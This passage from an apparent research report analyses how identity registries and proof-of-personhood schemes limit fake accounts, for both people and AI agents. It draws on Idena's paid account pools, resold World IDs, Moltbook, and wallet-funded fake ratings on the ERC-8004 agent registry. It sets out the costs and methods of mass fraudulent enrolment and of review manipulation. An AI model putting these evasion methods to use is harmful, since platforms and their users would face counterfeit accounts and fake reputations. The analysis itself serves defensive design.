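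Tokens are the weakest basis for a ban, because a site can end a session but cannot recognise the same person when they spend another token. The issuer knows which wallet pseudonym received tokens but not where the person spent them, so the site has nothing useful to report to the issuer. For a forum that expects to remove abusive users, a fixed pseudonym with k = 1 seems much better.

### PACT and MoLE

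A group of browser makers and internet companies is working on a system that would let some penalties carry over without identifying anyone. Mozilla (2026) calls it Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), and the technical proposals behind it are called MoLE. The proposals are meant to limit how much each visitor can do, not to give each person one account.

PACT starts from something scarce that a user already has, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an established account. The company that provides it, called an Anchor, gives the user anonymous tokens known as Endorsements. A website's Moderator, often the site itself, exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential. The Moderator learns only that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts, not which one.

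The Credential contains a hidden counter. Each time the user presents it, the Moderator can test whether the counter is high enough and then raise or lower it, without seeing its value or linking the visit to earlier ones. If several sites share a Moderator, bad behaviour on one reduces the user's access to all of them. The Moderator can also cut a user off by refusing to return an updated Credential.

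This partly solves the problem with bans, but a banned user who gets another Endorsement can start again with a new Credential. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a version in which Endorsements last for one epoch and the Moderator rejects repeats only within that epoch. A ban could therefore lapse when the next epoch starts, unless the Anchor refused to endorse the user again.

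PACT is also a weak limit on Sybil accounts, because it counts subscriptions and phone numbers, and one operator can have many of each. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user. Hiding the Anchor makes the limit weaker, because a Moderator that accepts both bank customers and holders of free email accounts has to give them all the same initial access. Mozilla says this would in practice be the level suited to the weakest Anchor.

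MoLE has an option that comes closer to a limit per person. The user proves in zero knowledge that they hold an official digital document, and the proof includes a code that stays the same for that document throughout an epoch. Schlesinger and colleagues warn that the number of Endorsements per user has no upper limit unless the document's issuer helps control it. Porcelli also points out that the code does not depend on the site. If Anna used the document with two Moderators in the same epoch, they could link her. If the Moderators shared a list of used codes to stop repeats, she could use the document with only one of them in that epoch.

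Cloudflare is developing PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, and the group plans to submit it for standardisation, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reported that it was not yet live at the end of July. The MoLE drafts, dated 6 July, are proposals by three individuals at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, and they expire on 7 January 2027 unless renewed. The IETF, which sets internet standards, has opened a mailing list for the work but not a working group. Mozilla says many details are still open and the whole system needs a thorough security analysis.

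### Who is left out, and who can be cut off

A limit that depends on an official identity record excludes everyone who does not have one. The Clear Human Web excludes residents of countries outside the EU and anyone without a device that can run the wallet. PACT would let such people use CAPTCHAs or an ordinary login instead, but an operator of fake accounts could do the same.

A platform can admit more people by accepting more issuers, but this raises the limit for anyone who qualifies with several. If the forum added a fourth issuer that gave two tokens to anyone with a foreign passport, someone who qualified with all four could have seven accounts instead of five. EU identity records have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because each has to be unique only within its Member State.

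The state can cut Anna off from every site that requires tokens by revoking her identity record, which no single platform can do. It does not need to know which sites she uses. She can't get any more tokens, and she loses access once her current ones expire, which would take at most a month with monthly epochs. Shorter epochs would stop a thief with a stolen identity sooner, but they would give Anna less time to appeal against a mistake.

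With pseudonyms, the effect of suspending Anna depends on how often the platform asks for proof. In *BISON*, the provider takes part in every login, so suspending her would lock her out of all her accounts immediately. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that a platform could use the wallet only to open or recover an account, with a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device) for everyday use. Anna's existing accounts would then keep working after a revocation, but so would accounts opened with a stolen identity, unless the platform checked again later.

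## How one operator obtains many valid enrolments

The registry counts identifiers, not the people who control them, so on a forum that allows one account per person, an operator who controls 1,000 enrolled identifiers can have 1,000 accounts. The operator can pay real people to enrol, use stolen or invented identities, recruit people who hold more than one identifier, or find an issuer that does not check properly. Most of these methods leave no trace in the registry.

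### Paying people to enrol

When the marketing firm pays 200 people to enrol once each, there are no duplicates to detect. The applicants also pass the identity checks, because they are all who they say they are.

Adler and colleagues note that operators have long paid people in low-wage countries to run many false personas each. Now that software can write the posts, an operator may need such workers only to enrol. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) warns that an attacker with money could hire as many real people as needed through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

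An operator can also use software to hire people. Porcelli cites a 2026 study by Pulak Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents offer people money for tasks, including credential fraud and getting around login checks. About a third of the offers came through programmatic channels, and the median payment was $25. Because these payments were for single tasks rather than lasting control of someone's identity, they are only a rough guide to what an enrolment would cost.

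### Why a "non-transferable" token can change hands

According to both Italian papers, nobody can transfer the token a person receives at enrolment. Buccafurri and colleagues base this on a challenge that the person's device must answer with its private key. The challenge stops someone who has copied only the token from using it, but it does not stop Anna from giving the key away.

Suppose the public key in Anna's token has the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and her private exponent is 7. A provider sends the challenge 2. Her phone answers with 2⁷ mod 33 = 29, and the provider confirms that 29³ mod 33 = 2. Anyone who knows the private exponent can give the same answer, so the exchange proves that someone has the key but doesn't show who that person is.

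Anna could send the marketing firm her private key or lend it her phone. A secure chip that never releases the key would prevent copying, but the firm could still forward each challenge to her phone and use the answer. The firm could also create the key pair itself and have Anna enrol with the public key, so she would never have the private key.

A transferred token is of limited use in the SPID protocol because the next provider still checks the applicant's documents. But a platform that accepts a login or a wallet pseudonym relies on keys, so if the firm has Anna's login details or the secret in her wallet, it can control her accounts.

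*Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026), a paper on the European wallet, defines pooling resistance as assurance that all the credentials someone presents belong to the same person. The token check lacks this assurance. Adding it would stop a thief from combining his own token with Anna's documents, but it would not stop the firm from using Anna's token and documents together, with her help.

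### What happened at Idena

The best evidence on paid enrolment comes from Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019 to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) analyses its records up to May 2022.

Idena required all participants to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, at the same time worldwide, every one to three weeks. It did not use identity documents. This is the kind of simultaneous test that Douceur argued was necessary. The researchers estimate, from anecdotal evidence, that a very capable person could keep up two accounts, or rarely three. They report that bots failed to create accounts during the period studied.

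Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings in the account. Anyone with the private key could withdraw that money, but doing so destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the money and destroy the account after the sale, which gave people a good reason not to buy one.

Operators instead paid people to turn up for each test and kept the keys themselves. Some distributed modified versions of the software that hid the key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 paid participants. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts, and images from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part.

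In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join a declared pool under one operator, which made the groups visible. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that someone other than the participants controlled their keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once or sending all their earnings to one place. With minor exceptions, all 31 pools showed every sign. The researchers then counted pools that had sent money to each other as one entity, which left 23 entities.

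By May 2022, these 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. The three largest had about 19% of the accounts. The network had roughly 15,000 accounts at the time, so the 23 entities averaged about 260 each.

The arrangement was profitable because labour was cheap. An account usually earned between $2 and $14 per period for about half an hour's work. The researchers put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. At those rates, an operator would have spent between $0.36 and $1.09 per account.

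Blockchain records do not show private agreements, and some participants may have willingly handed over their keys in return for a service. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this unlikely for most of the large pools, partly because they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints from customers. Whether participants were willing hardly matters for a limit on accounts, because one operator had the keys either way. The 40% figure may well be too low, since it leaves out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of the accounts. One of the three researchers founded Idena and two hold its tokens, but that interest would more naturally lead them to understate the problem.

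Unlike Idena, a registry based on tax codes would pay no rewards, so an operator would have to profit from what the accounts do. It would also ask people to enrol only once, which makes each account cheaper to keep. People may be more reluctant to rent out an official identity than an Idena account, but the study cannot show how much more.

### The trade in World IDs

World, formerly Worldcoin, checks uniqueness more directly than a tax code can. Its Orb device photographs a person's face and irises before World issues a World ID (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). Someone who tries to enrol again should be rejected, whatever documents they carry. Porcelli reports that World says it has verified about 18 million people.

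People have nevertheless sold the resulting IDs. In 2023 Worldcoin told The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, that it had found people accepting incentives to sign up and have the ID delivered to someone else's app. The buyer then controls the ID from the start, as when the marketing firm creates Anna's key. Worldcoin responded by changing the in-person sign-up and replacing fixed QR codes with ones that change. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from the same year that sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, at one point allegedly for $30.

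The more recent evidence is weaker. Traders Union's *ZachXBT сompares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reports that ZachXBT, an online investigator, shared a screenshot of verified accounts offered for as little as $0.50. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Spike as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million* dates the accusation to April 2026 and calls the accounts "KYC-verified". That term usually refers to document checks, so it is unclear whether the accounts came with an iris-verified World ID. The screenshot also doesn't prove that anyone bought a working account at that price.

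### Stolen and invented identities

Stolen identities are plentiful. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a breach allegedly traced to the company IDScan.net. The duplicate check detects a stolen identity only if its owner has already enrolled.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 stolen identities, and 90% of the owners are already in the registry. A working global check would stop about 9,000 of the applications. If the identity check then caught 95% of the remaining 1,000, the operator would get 50 enrolments. The same operator would get 500 on the day the registry opened, when nobody was enrolled. Each fraudulent enrolment would also keep the real owner from enrolling later. These rates are invented to show how the two checks combine.

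Bulk use of stolen identities would at least set off many alarms, nine thousand for nine thousand matches. Buccafurri and colleagues suggest using alarms to look for coordinated attacks and weak providers. Paid enrolment produces no alarms, so a careful operator has a reason to prefer it.

The duplicate check doesn't detect an invented identity, because a made-up identity number matches nothing. The provider has to ask the body that issues the numbers whether this one exists and belongs to a living person with the details given, not just check that its format is right. SPID providers check applicants' details against outside sources such as SCIPAFI, an Italian government system for preventing identity theft.

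The provider also has to connect the identifier to the applicant, and some remote checks do this better than others. Image generators can forge a convincing picture of an identity card but not the digital signature on its chip, which requires the state's private key. SPID permits checks that rely on pictures as well as checks that read the chip. One remote option accepts a paper identity card or driving licence with a confirming bank transfer, and an employee reviews the application afterwards. Buccafurri and colleagues also mention that there are new techniques for attacking older systems, which include webcam sessions with an operator.

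### People with more than one identifier

A person with two citizenships may have two national numbers, which the duplicate check treats as belonging to two different people. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019), which proposes using national identity cards and electronic passports to limit accounts on a blockchain, accepts this weakness because the number of identifiers per person stays small.

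A person can also enrol more than once within one country if the registry accepts several kinds of number. If provider A enrols people by tax code and provider B by passport number, Ben the restaurant owner can enrol once with each. Requiring every provider to use the same kind of number would prevent this.

A person could also enrol twice if their identity number is replaced. For example, recalculating an Italian tax code after a legal change of name would give a different code. The provider could prevent the second enrolment by submitting both codes so that the registry could retire the old entry. But the provider would have to know that the old code existed, which probably means asking the state.

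No comparable fix exists across borders unless the countries share records. Matching names and birth dates would confuse different people who share both and miss anyone whose name has two spellings. An iris scan would identify the same person under either nationality, but every issuer would have to collect biometrics.

These gaps help Ben more than they help a large operator. If people had 1.1 identifiers on average and each identifier allowed one account, an operator would need about 9,100 people to get 10,000 accounts, instead of 10,000 people.

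### Careless and corrupt issuers

An operator with a cooperative issuer does not need to recruit anyone. The issuer can enrol invented people, and each one will pass the duplicate check as a new customer. If the issuer uses real people's identifiers without their knowledge, the check finds no duplicate until those people try to enrol elsewhere and fail.

An honest issuer's system can also have flaws that let an attacker in. Costa found a critical flaw in Poste Italiane's SPID system that could give someone more access than they should have. Poste fixed it, and nothing in the account of the flaw suggests that anyone had used it to create false identities.

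The alarms in the SPID protocol would not expose a corrupt issuer, because its false enrolments all count as successes. The central service could watch for an issuer whose customer numbers grow implausibly fast. A regulator could also pick records at random and ask the issuer for proof that the people exist. If 1% of an issuer's records were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time. The regulator would have to see real identities, but the other issuers and the central service would not.

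Platforms can stop accepting a false issuer once it is discovered, but this also cuts off its honest customers. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain the list of accepted issuers and how quickly a bad one should be removed. An issuer with millions of customers would be hard to remove for the sake of 10,000 false ones.

### What many accounts cost

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes measuring a system by what an attacker pays for each identity after the first. Ideally, the first identity would be free and every later one infinitely expensive.

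An operator who wants M accounts on a platform that allows k per person needs M/k enrolments. If control of one enrolment costs c, the operator pays M × c / k. The table gives the cost of 10,000 accounts. The $25 figure is illustrative, and the other two are the alleged prices of World accounts.

| Price of one enrolment | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 (alleged offer, 2026) | $5,000 | $1,000 |
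| $25 (illustrative) | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| $30 (alleged price, 2023) | $300,000 | $60,000 |

Solving the CAPTCHAs for 10,000 sign-ups costs at most $50 at the prices Ousat and colleagues found. A registry with k = 1 and a price of $25 would therefore multiply that cost by 5,000. With k = 5 and a price of $0.50, it would multiply the cost by only 20.

A platform that already asks for a phone number or an identity document should instead compare c/k with the market price of an account that has passed those checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* surveyed several sites that openly claim to sell accounts that are already identity-checked or "aged", meaning old enough to look established. Even after a registry opens, an operator can avoid it by buying old accounts from such sites if the forum requires enrolment only for new ones.

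The cost per account falls when the operator uses the same enrolments on several platforms. Across 20 platforms with k = 1, the $250,000 comes to $1.25 per account.

The cost per identity can also fall over time. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) defines C(s,T) as the least an attacker must spend to keep the influence of s participants for T periods. It proves that this cost grows more slowly than s × T if the attacker can divide a resource, add up the influence it gives, reuse it in later periods and move it between identities, as with computing hardware and money. The cost grows at least in proportion to s × T if each participant needs a separate channel whose output nobody can transfer or save for later.

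An enrolment that an operator buys once and keeps is a one-time cost, like the hardware. The operator pays the same $250,000 whether the accounts run for one month or five years, unless the platform bans accounts or the seller takes the enrolment back. Maleki and colleagues accordingly say their guarantee covers systems such as World ID only to the extent that people cannot resell or share the credential and AI agents cannot generate it.

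Bans can turn the purchase into a running cost. With k = 1 and fixed pseudonyms, if the forum removed 10% of the operator's accounts each month, replacing them would cost $25,000 a month, or $500 at a price of $0.50 per enrolment.

### Making enrolments harder to sell

Account recovery can discourage sales by letting the seller cheat the buyer, as Idena's locked earnings did. If Anna can go back to her provider and replace the key she sold, a buyer has to worry that she will. Worldcoin said in 2023 that users could reclaim their World ID by having an Orb scan them again, but Ohlhaver and colleagues found that this was still unavailable that December. The risk matters less to a buyer whose campaign lasts only a week. The deterrent also depends on sellers knowing about recovery and being able to use it safely.

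Two cryptographic designs that Porcelli cites put the seller at risk instead. Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues propose anonymous tokens that reveal their owner if they are used more than a set number of times in one place. Anna then couldn't safely sell the same allowance to two firms, and a careless buyer could expose her name. But a buyer who stays within the limit reveals nothing, so the design mainly enforces k without requiring an issuer to count.

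In the other design, by Kretzler and Li, a seller who helps a buyer spend a token risks letting the buyer steal the secret behind all her tokens. That risk deters Anna if she uses the secret for things she cares about, but it does little to deter someone who enrolled only to sell or who has already given the firm everything. A firm that wants to keep renting from the same people also has a reason not to steal their secrets. Neither design is a standard, and Porcelli says that adapting either to his scheme would require new wallet functions.

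A platform can also check repeatedly that the enrolled person is present. World now sells a version of this for video calls. According to Torpey, it became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026 and lets participants prove they are people, not deepfakes. World has also proposed comparing the user's face with the enrolled one on the user's own phone. In its white paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, World concedes that nobody can be fully sure what software the phone is running or whether the camera image is real.

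Even with a perfect presence check, an operator can pay the person to be present, as Maleki and colleagues acknowledge in *Human Challenge Oracle*. The cost depends on wages and on how often the checks happen.

At Indonesian wages, half an hour of work every two weeks would cost about $9.40 per account per year, or $94,000 for 10,000 accounts. If challenges were hourly and one worker could pass 20 an hour, keeping 10,000 accounts active day and night would take 500 workers at any moment and cost about $3.2 million a year. But honest users would also have to pass a challenge every hour, and an operator could save most of the money by activating each account only when it was needed for a post.

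### Operators who can afford it

A fixed cost per account stops an operator only when each account costs more than it brings in. At $25 each, 240 enrolments cost $6,000. That many accounts would match the average influence network Meta removed in the first half of 2026, and a government or large company could easily afford them. Someone who earns a few cents from each spam account would probably give up. At Idena, accounts earned more than they cost, so operators made more profit by adding more of them.

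Stopping a rich operator would require each additional account to cost more than the one before. The registry cannot impose this increase, because it cannot distinguish the operator's ten-thousandth enrolment from a new person's first.

Idena did something similar for voting. From March 2021, each declared pool had one vote, however many accounts it contained. By May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held about 61% of all accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. The rule depended on operators declaring their pools, which they did because they then didn't have to run separate software for each account. An operator who hires people to post on a forum gains nothing by declaring that their accounts form a pool.

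## What happens when the registrant is a software agent

Most of the enrolments described so far use a real person's identifier, either sold by that person or stolen. An AI agent has no such identifier of its own. If an agent applies to provider B in its own right, the protocol stops at the first step because there is no tax code to hash. B can refuse the application, enrol the person the agent works for, or accept an identifier made for agents, such as a registration number or a cryptographic key.

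Only the identity check in enrolment requires a human. A software agent can do almost everything else, including creating a key pair, answering the central service's challenge and storing the token.

Refusing to enrol agents keeps the count of people accurate, but it does not keep agents off the platform. Anna can enrol and then give her agent the login. This may be acceptable for a forum, since each account still stands for one enrolled person. It does not help a site used mainly by agents, such as a search service that programs pay to use. Such a site needs to tell whether a thousand agents belong to many customers or to one.

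### What counts as one agent

A duplicate check needs an identifier that stays the same when an applicant applies again and differs between applicants. It is hard to find anything about an agent that meets both conditions.

A registry cannot identify an agent by its model, because millions of people may use agents that run on the same one. A hash of the model would make all those agents duplicates. Adding each agent's instructions to the hash would separate them, but changing one word of the instructions would then produce a new agent. Registering each running copy does not work either, because an operator can start a hundred copies in the morning and stop them at night.

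That leaves keys and account numbers, which most systems use. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on a blockchain as an identifier with a set of keys, a list of declared capabilities, a reference to a model and a level of autonomy. An operator can copy or change any of these. In the toy registry, an agent whose public key hashes to 2 would get the code 18. If its operator made a second key, which takes a fraction of a second, and that key hashed to 3, the same agent would also get the code 42, and the registry would count it as two agents.

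In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) goes further than most in trying to make an agent a distinct individual. Suzuki built a small neural network and computed all its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from a private key. The agent records each step on a test version of the Solana blockchain, with a proof that it is still using those weights. It ran for 2.36 days without a rejected step, and the blockchain rejected a substitute network when Suzuki tried one.

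The method Suzuki tested shows that the same network is still acting under the same key, which helps hold an agent to its record. It does not limit how many agents one operator has. In the tests, agents with different keys behaved differently, while two copies with the same key stayed identical. An operator can therefore create a distinct agent by using a new key, or run two copies of an agent under the same key. A single master secret can also generate any number of keys, as cryptocurrency wallets already do. The network had only 416 weights, so the method is far from working on a large language model.

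### Agent registries on public blockchains

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, lets anyone register an agent, and agents can register themselves. Each agent receives the next free number, which is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else. The agent's registration can link to a file describing what it does. A second registry collects ratings to help strangers decide whether to deal with an agent.

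Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in late January 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but few seemed to be in use, since only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total there, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. But counting wallets does not show how many operators there are. The platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses. Ownership looks much more even on BNB Smart Chain, but the same sentence describing a trading agent appears in the files of 49,187 agents across the three blockchains, almost all of them on that chain.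 This could be one operator with many wallets or one company with many customers, and the registry's data cannot show which.

The ratings are in worse condition. The registry blocks ratings of an agent from its owner's address, but the owner can create another wallet and rate the agent from there. A new wallet needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and who had first funded that sender. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original source, who made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

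Two strangers who withdraw from the same cryptocurrency exchange could have the same first funder, so a shared funder does not prove a shared operator. The rule that Xiong and colleagues describe excludes smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) but not exchanges, so the percentages may include some independent reviewers. The rule can also miss operators, including one on Base who used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. The researchers found this group by tracing who had operated the contract.

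Reviewers can attach evidence that they paid for a service, but on Base they declared a proof of payment in only 770 of about 122,800 ratings. Flagged reviewers wrote 713 of those, or 92.6%, and the same share of the ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues say this is because nobody verifies the proofs, so a reviewer can write anything in that field.

Verification alone would probably not solve the problem. Of the 770 proofs, 669 contain a code that matches a real payment, and all but one of those payments went to the same shared escrow account. The escrow later pays the agent that did the work, minus fees. An operator with two wallets could therefore pay its own agent, get most of the money back and have a genuine receipt.

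Manipulation is very cheap. Suppose an agent has ten ratings that average 80, the highest possible rating is 100, and customers trust agents with an average of at least 90. The operator needs ten more ratings of 100, because (10 × 80 + 10 × 100) / 20 = 90. At the median fee on Base of $0.0027 per rating, this costs less than three cents. Most real agents need fewer, and the median agent needs just one. (The registry does not in fact cap ratings at 100, so one absurdly large number is enough.)

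Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal rather than per address, and suggest grouping reviewers by funding source or certified identity. Grouping by funding source would work until operators learned to fund each wallet separately. A certified identity requires an issuer that checks people, and that issuer would again need a duplicate check.

### Moltbook's agents and their owners

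Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, had the same problem on a larger scale. Within days it reported 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet and listed only about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so a short program could register millions of agents.

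Moltbook's counts of agents and owners are both unreliable, and so is the common reading of their ratio as 88 agents per person. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that linking an agent to a human is optional, so an unlinked agent could belong to anyone. The owners are accounts on X, not verified people, so one person may well be behind several of them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 of these accounts and found that 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that some people created them just for Moltbook.

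*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, roughly 12% of those registered, had posted or commented. Dividing that by the 17,000 owners gives a rough average of 11 active agents per owner, which is probably a better guide to how much one owner could affect the discussion. Some agents plainly came in batches. In an early sample of 22,020, *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 31% belonged to groups of three or more with the same basic name, and the largest group had 167 members.

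A limit of one agent per owner would have cut the number of agents sharply, but an operator could have got around it by opening more X accounts. The limit would be effective only if it applied to each enrolled person rather than each X account.

Some of Moltbook's apparent agents may have been people. Wiz found that a person could post as an agent by sending a simple web request. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which followed 175,036 Moltbook accounts over 61 days, could not determine which were autonomous, which followed a person's directions and which a person operated by hand. An agent-only site therefore has to detect people posing as agents, the reverse of the CAPTCHA problem, and has no better test for it.

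### Counting the person behind the agents

The alternative is to let a person register any number of agents and count them all as that person. World's AgentKit does this using World IDs. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* and Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describe how it works at two companies that sell services to agents:

1. Anna verifies herself at an Orb and gets a World ID.
2. She registers her agent's wallet in AgentBook, a smart contract on World's own blockchain, which links the wallet to her World ID without giving her name. She can do the same for other agents.
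3. When her agent visits a site, it signs a message with the wallet's private key. The message names the page it wants and expires quickly, so nobody can reuse it later.
4. The site verifies the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns a code called a humanId.
5. The site counts the visit against that humanId.

Exa, which runs a search engine for AI agents, gives each verified person 100 free searches a month, shared by all their agents. Registering more wallets does not increase this allowance. If Anna has three agents and two of them have used 60 and 30 searches, the third has ten left. After that, her agents have to pay. Exa has a separate allowance of 100 for retrieving page contents.

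When each World ID gets 100 free searches a month, an operator gains nothing by creating more agent copies, keys or wallets, though these are still free to make. ERC-8004 and Moltbook lack this property. The World ID limit depends on how hard it is to get another ID, so an operator who rents 200 of them gets 20,000 free searches a month.

Some sites accept AgentKit without counting how many sessions each person runs. Browserbase, for example, rents out web browsers for agents to control. An agent that pays and proves through AgentKit that a human is behind it gets a browser that some bot-detection services recognise, while one that only pays gets a standard browser. This shows those services that a verified person is responsible for the agent, but not whether the same person is behind a thousand other sessions.

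### One code for every site

Browserbase says agents can prove there is a human behind them without revealing who it is. A site does not learn Anna's name, but different sites may be able to tell that they are dealing with the same person. AgentLair (2026), a service that lets agents send email, published sample code for checking an agent. The code looks up the humanId using the wallet's address and its blockchain. It does not supply the site's name, so the lookup cannot return a different humanId for each site. Exa describes the same kind of lookup. It therefore appears that Anna has the same humanId everywhere, and that Exa and AgentLair could use it to match their records of her.

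Using a separate wallet for each site would not help Anna, because both wallets lead to the same humanId. A site might not need another site's cooperation to link them, because AgentBook is a contract on a public blockchain. Anyone who knew two wallet addresses could look up whether they belonged to the same person. Base similarly warns developers about its own identity check, Base Verify, that once an app records a person's code next to their wallet on the blockchain, the pairing is permanent and public.

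Payments add to the problem because agents often pay with the same wallet that proves a human backs them, and payments on a public blockchain are visible to everyone. If Anna's shopping agent gives a shop her name and address, the shop could connect her name to her humanId, and then to any of her other wallets it came across.

The advantage of a single code is that sites could share bans and limits. A site that only wants to enforce its own limit could instead use one platform pseudonym for all of Anna's agents. In the *BISON* example, both agents would show the pseudonym 4 to the forum and 7 to the shop. The forum would know that they shared a principal, but the shop could not match them to the forum's records.

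hamr0, in *zkagent*, proposes a system of this kind. A person would scan their passport once with a phone and receive one anonymous tag per website, and all their agents would act under it. A ban on the tag would apply to every agent behind it. The project has not been built beyond a description and a reserved name. Its claim that a banned person has no second passport to register with is also too strong, since people with two nationalities often do, and the design would have to recognise the holder of a renewed passport with a new number.

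Even if Anna had a different code on each site, Exa could tell that all her searches came from one person, including those from her work agent and from the agent that helps her with a medical condition. If Exa only wanted to cap free use, Anna's phone could collect 100 anonymous tokens a month and divide them among her agents. Exa could then enforce the cap without knowing which searches came from the same person.

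### Delegation and signed requests

AgentKit shows that an agent has a human behind it, but not what the human has allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses this by extending the standards behind ordinary single sign-on. The user has an identity token from a login provider, a second token describes the agent, and a third records that the user has authorised the agent, for which purposes and for how long. Anna could let an agent read the forum and draft replies but not vote. If something went wrong, she could cancel that agent's permission without affecting her other agents.

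Delegation creates a chain of responsibility but doesn't limit Sybil accounts. The chain ends at an account with a login provider, so if Ben has accounts with five providers, his agents can appear to have five principals. The limit has to come from the identity at the end of the chain, for example a login backed by the blind registry. IETF's *KYAPay Profile* (2026), a draft format for tokens that agents carry, similarly defines an agent as software acting on behalf of a principal, which helps assign responsibility but doesn't require principals to be unique.

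Web Bot Auth lets a site verify only which company runs a bot. The bot signs its web requests, and the company publishes the matching public key on its website. A site can then admit a search engine's crawler and reject a bot that only copies the crawler's name. A related IETF draft, the HTTP Agent Profile, combines signed requests with a standard way for sites to ask agents for payment.

Suppose a million people use an agent from the same AI company. If the company signs every request with its own key, the forum can tell that the requests come from that company's service, but not whether two came from the same customer. The forum could block the service or limit its total traffic, but it couldn't limit each customer to one account. The company could add a code for each customer, but the forum would then have to trust the company's count. A bad operator can also set up a new website with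 a new key, or leave its requests unsigned and pretend to be an ordinary browser.

| Method | What a site can count | Does the code differ between sites? |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Registrations | No |
| AgentKit | People with a World ID | Apparently not |
| zkagent (planned) | Passport holders | Yes |
| Authenticated delegation | Accounts at a login provider | Depends on the provider |
| Web Bot Auth | Services that sign their requests | No |

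These methods can work together. An agent's request could carry the AI company's signature, Anna's permission and her pseudonym for that site. The one-per-human root credential listed in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would be used to count each person only once, but it would not cover principals that are not human.

### Companies as principals

Many agents work for organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* predicts that companies' agents will increasingly deal with agents belonging to customers, suppliers and strangers, sometimes on public infrastructure that nobody governs. An airline might reasonably run 500 agents on a travel site to answer passengers' questions. A limit of one account per principal would allow the airline only one account, the same as an individual.

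A company also has no iris to scan and no personal tax code, but the registry could hash its registration number instead. However, one person can set up many companies. If forming a company cost $100, an operator could have 1,000 principals for $100,000. That is four times the cost of renting 1,000 people's enrolments at the illustrative price of $25 each, so shell companies would not necessarily be cheaper. They would be more dependable, because the operator would own them and no seller could take an enrolment back. An operator who already had the companies for other reasons would pay nothing extra.

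A site could instead count the people who control a company. Many countries require companies to declare their owners, so if Ben ran three restaurants through three companies, an identity provider could link all three to his personal code. The site would have to decide whether the companies shared his personal allowance or had a separate one for business. Linking companies to their owners would also catch someone with 1,000 shell companies, unless that person paid others to appear as the owners. If a company had thousands of shareholders and no controlling owner, the site would have to count it by its registration number.

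Companies usually have less need for privacy than people do. In many countries anyone can search the company register, so hiding a registration number with blind RSA evaluation would achieve little. The airline's agents could simply display its name, backed by a signature that the site can verify. (A one-person business is an exception, since its name may identify the owner.)

Public labels let a site limit an operator's total influence rather than its number of accounts. The travel site could let the airline run all 500 agents to answer questions, show readers who they work for, and bar them from voting or writing reviews. Idena's rule of one vote per declared pool worked on the same principle. Both limits depend on operators declaring their accounts, and an airline that wanted to praise itself secretly would not do so. It could ask 200 employees to enrol as themselves and let its software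 write the reviews, and the registry would then show 200 people with one agent each.

### What a site can tell apart

Suppose a site receives three requests under Anna's credential. She made one herself, her agent made another, and a stranger's agent with a copy of her key made the third. All three have valid signatures and map to the same pseudonym.

If Anna's agent uses her browser and her login, the site can tell them apart only by behaviour. The reCAPTCHA v3 tests by Ousat and colleagues suggest that this evidence can be weak when the browser has a good history. Giving each agent its own key would let honest users label their agents. But Anna could let an agent use her personal key, or use an agent's key herself, so the label is reliable only if she uses the keys as intended.

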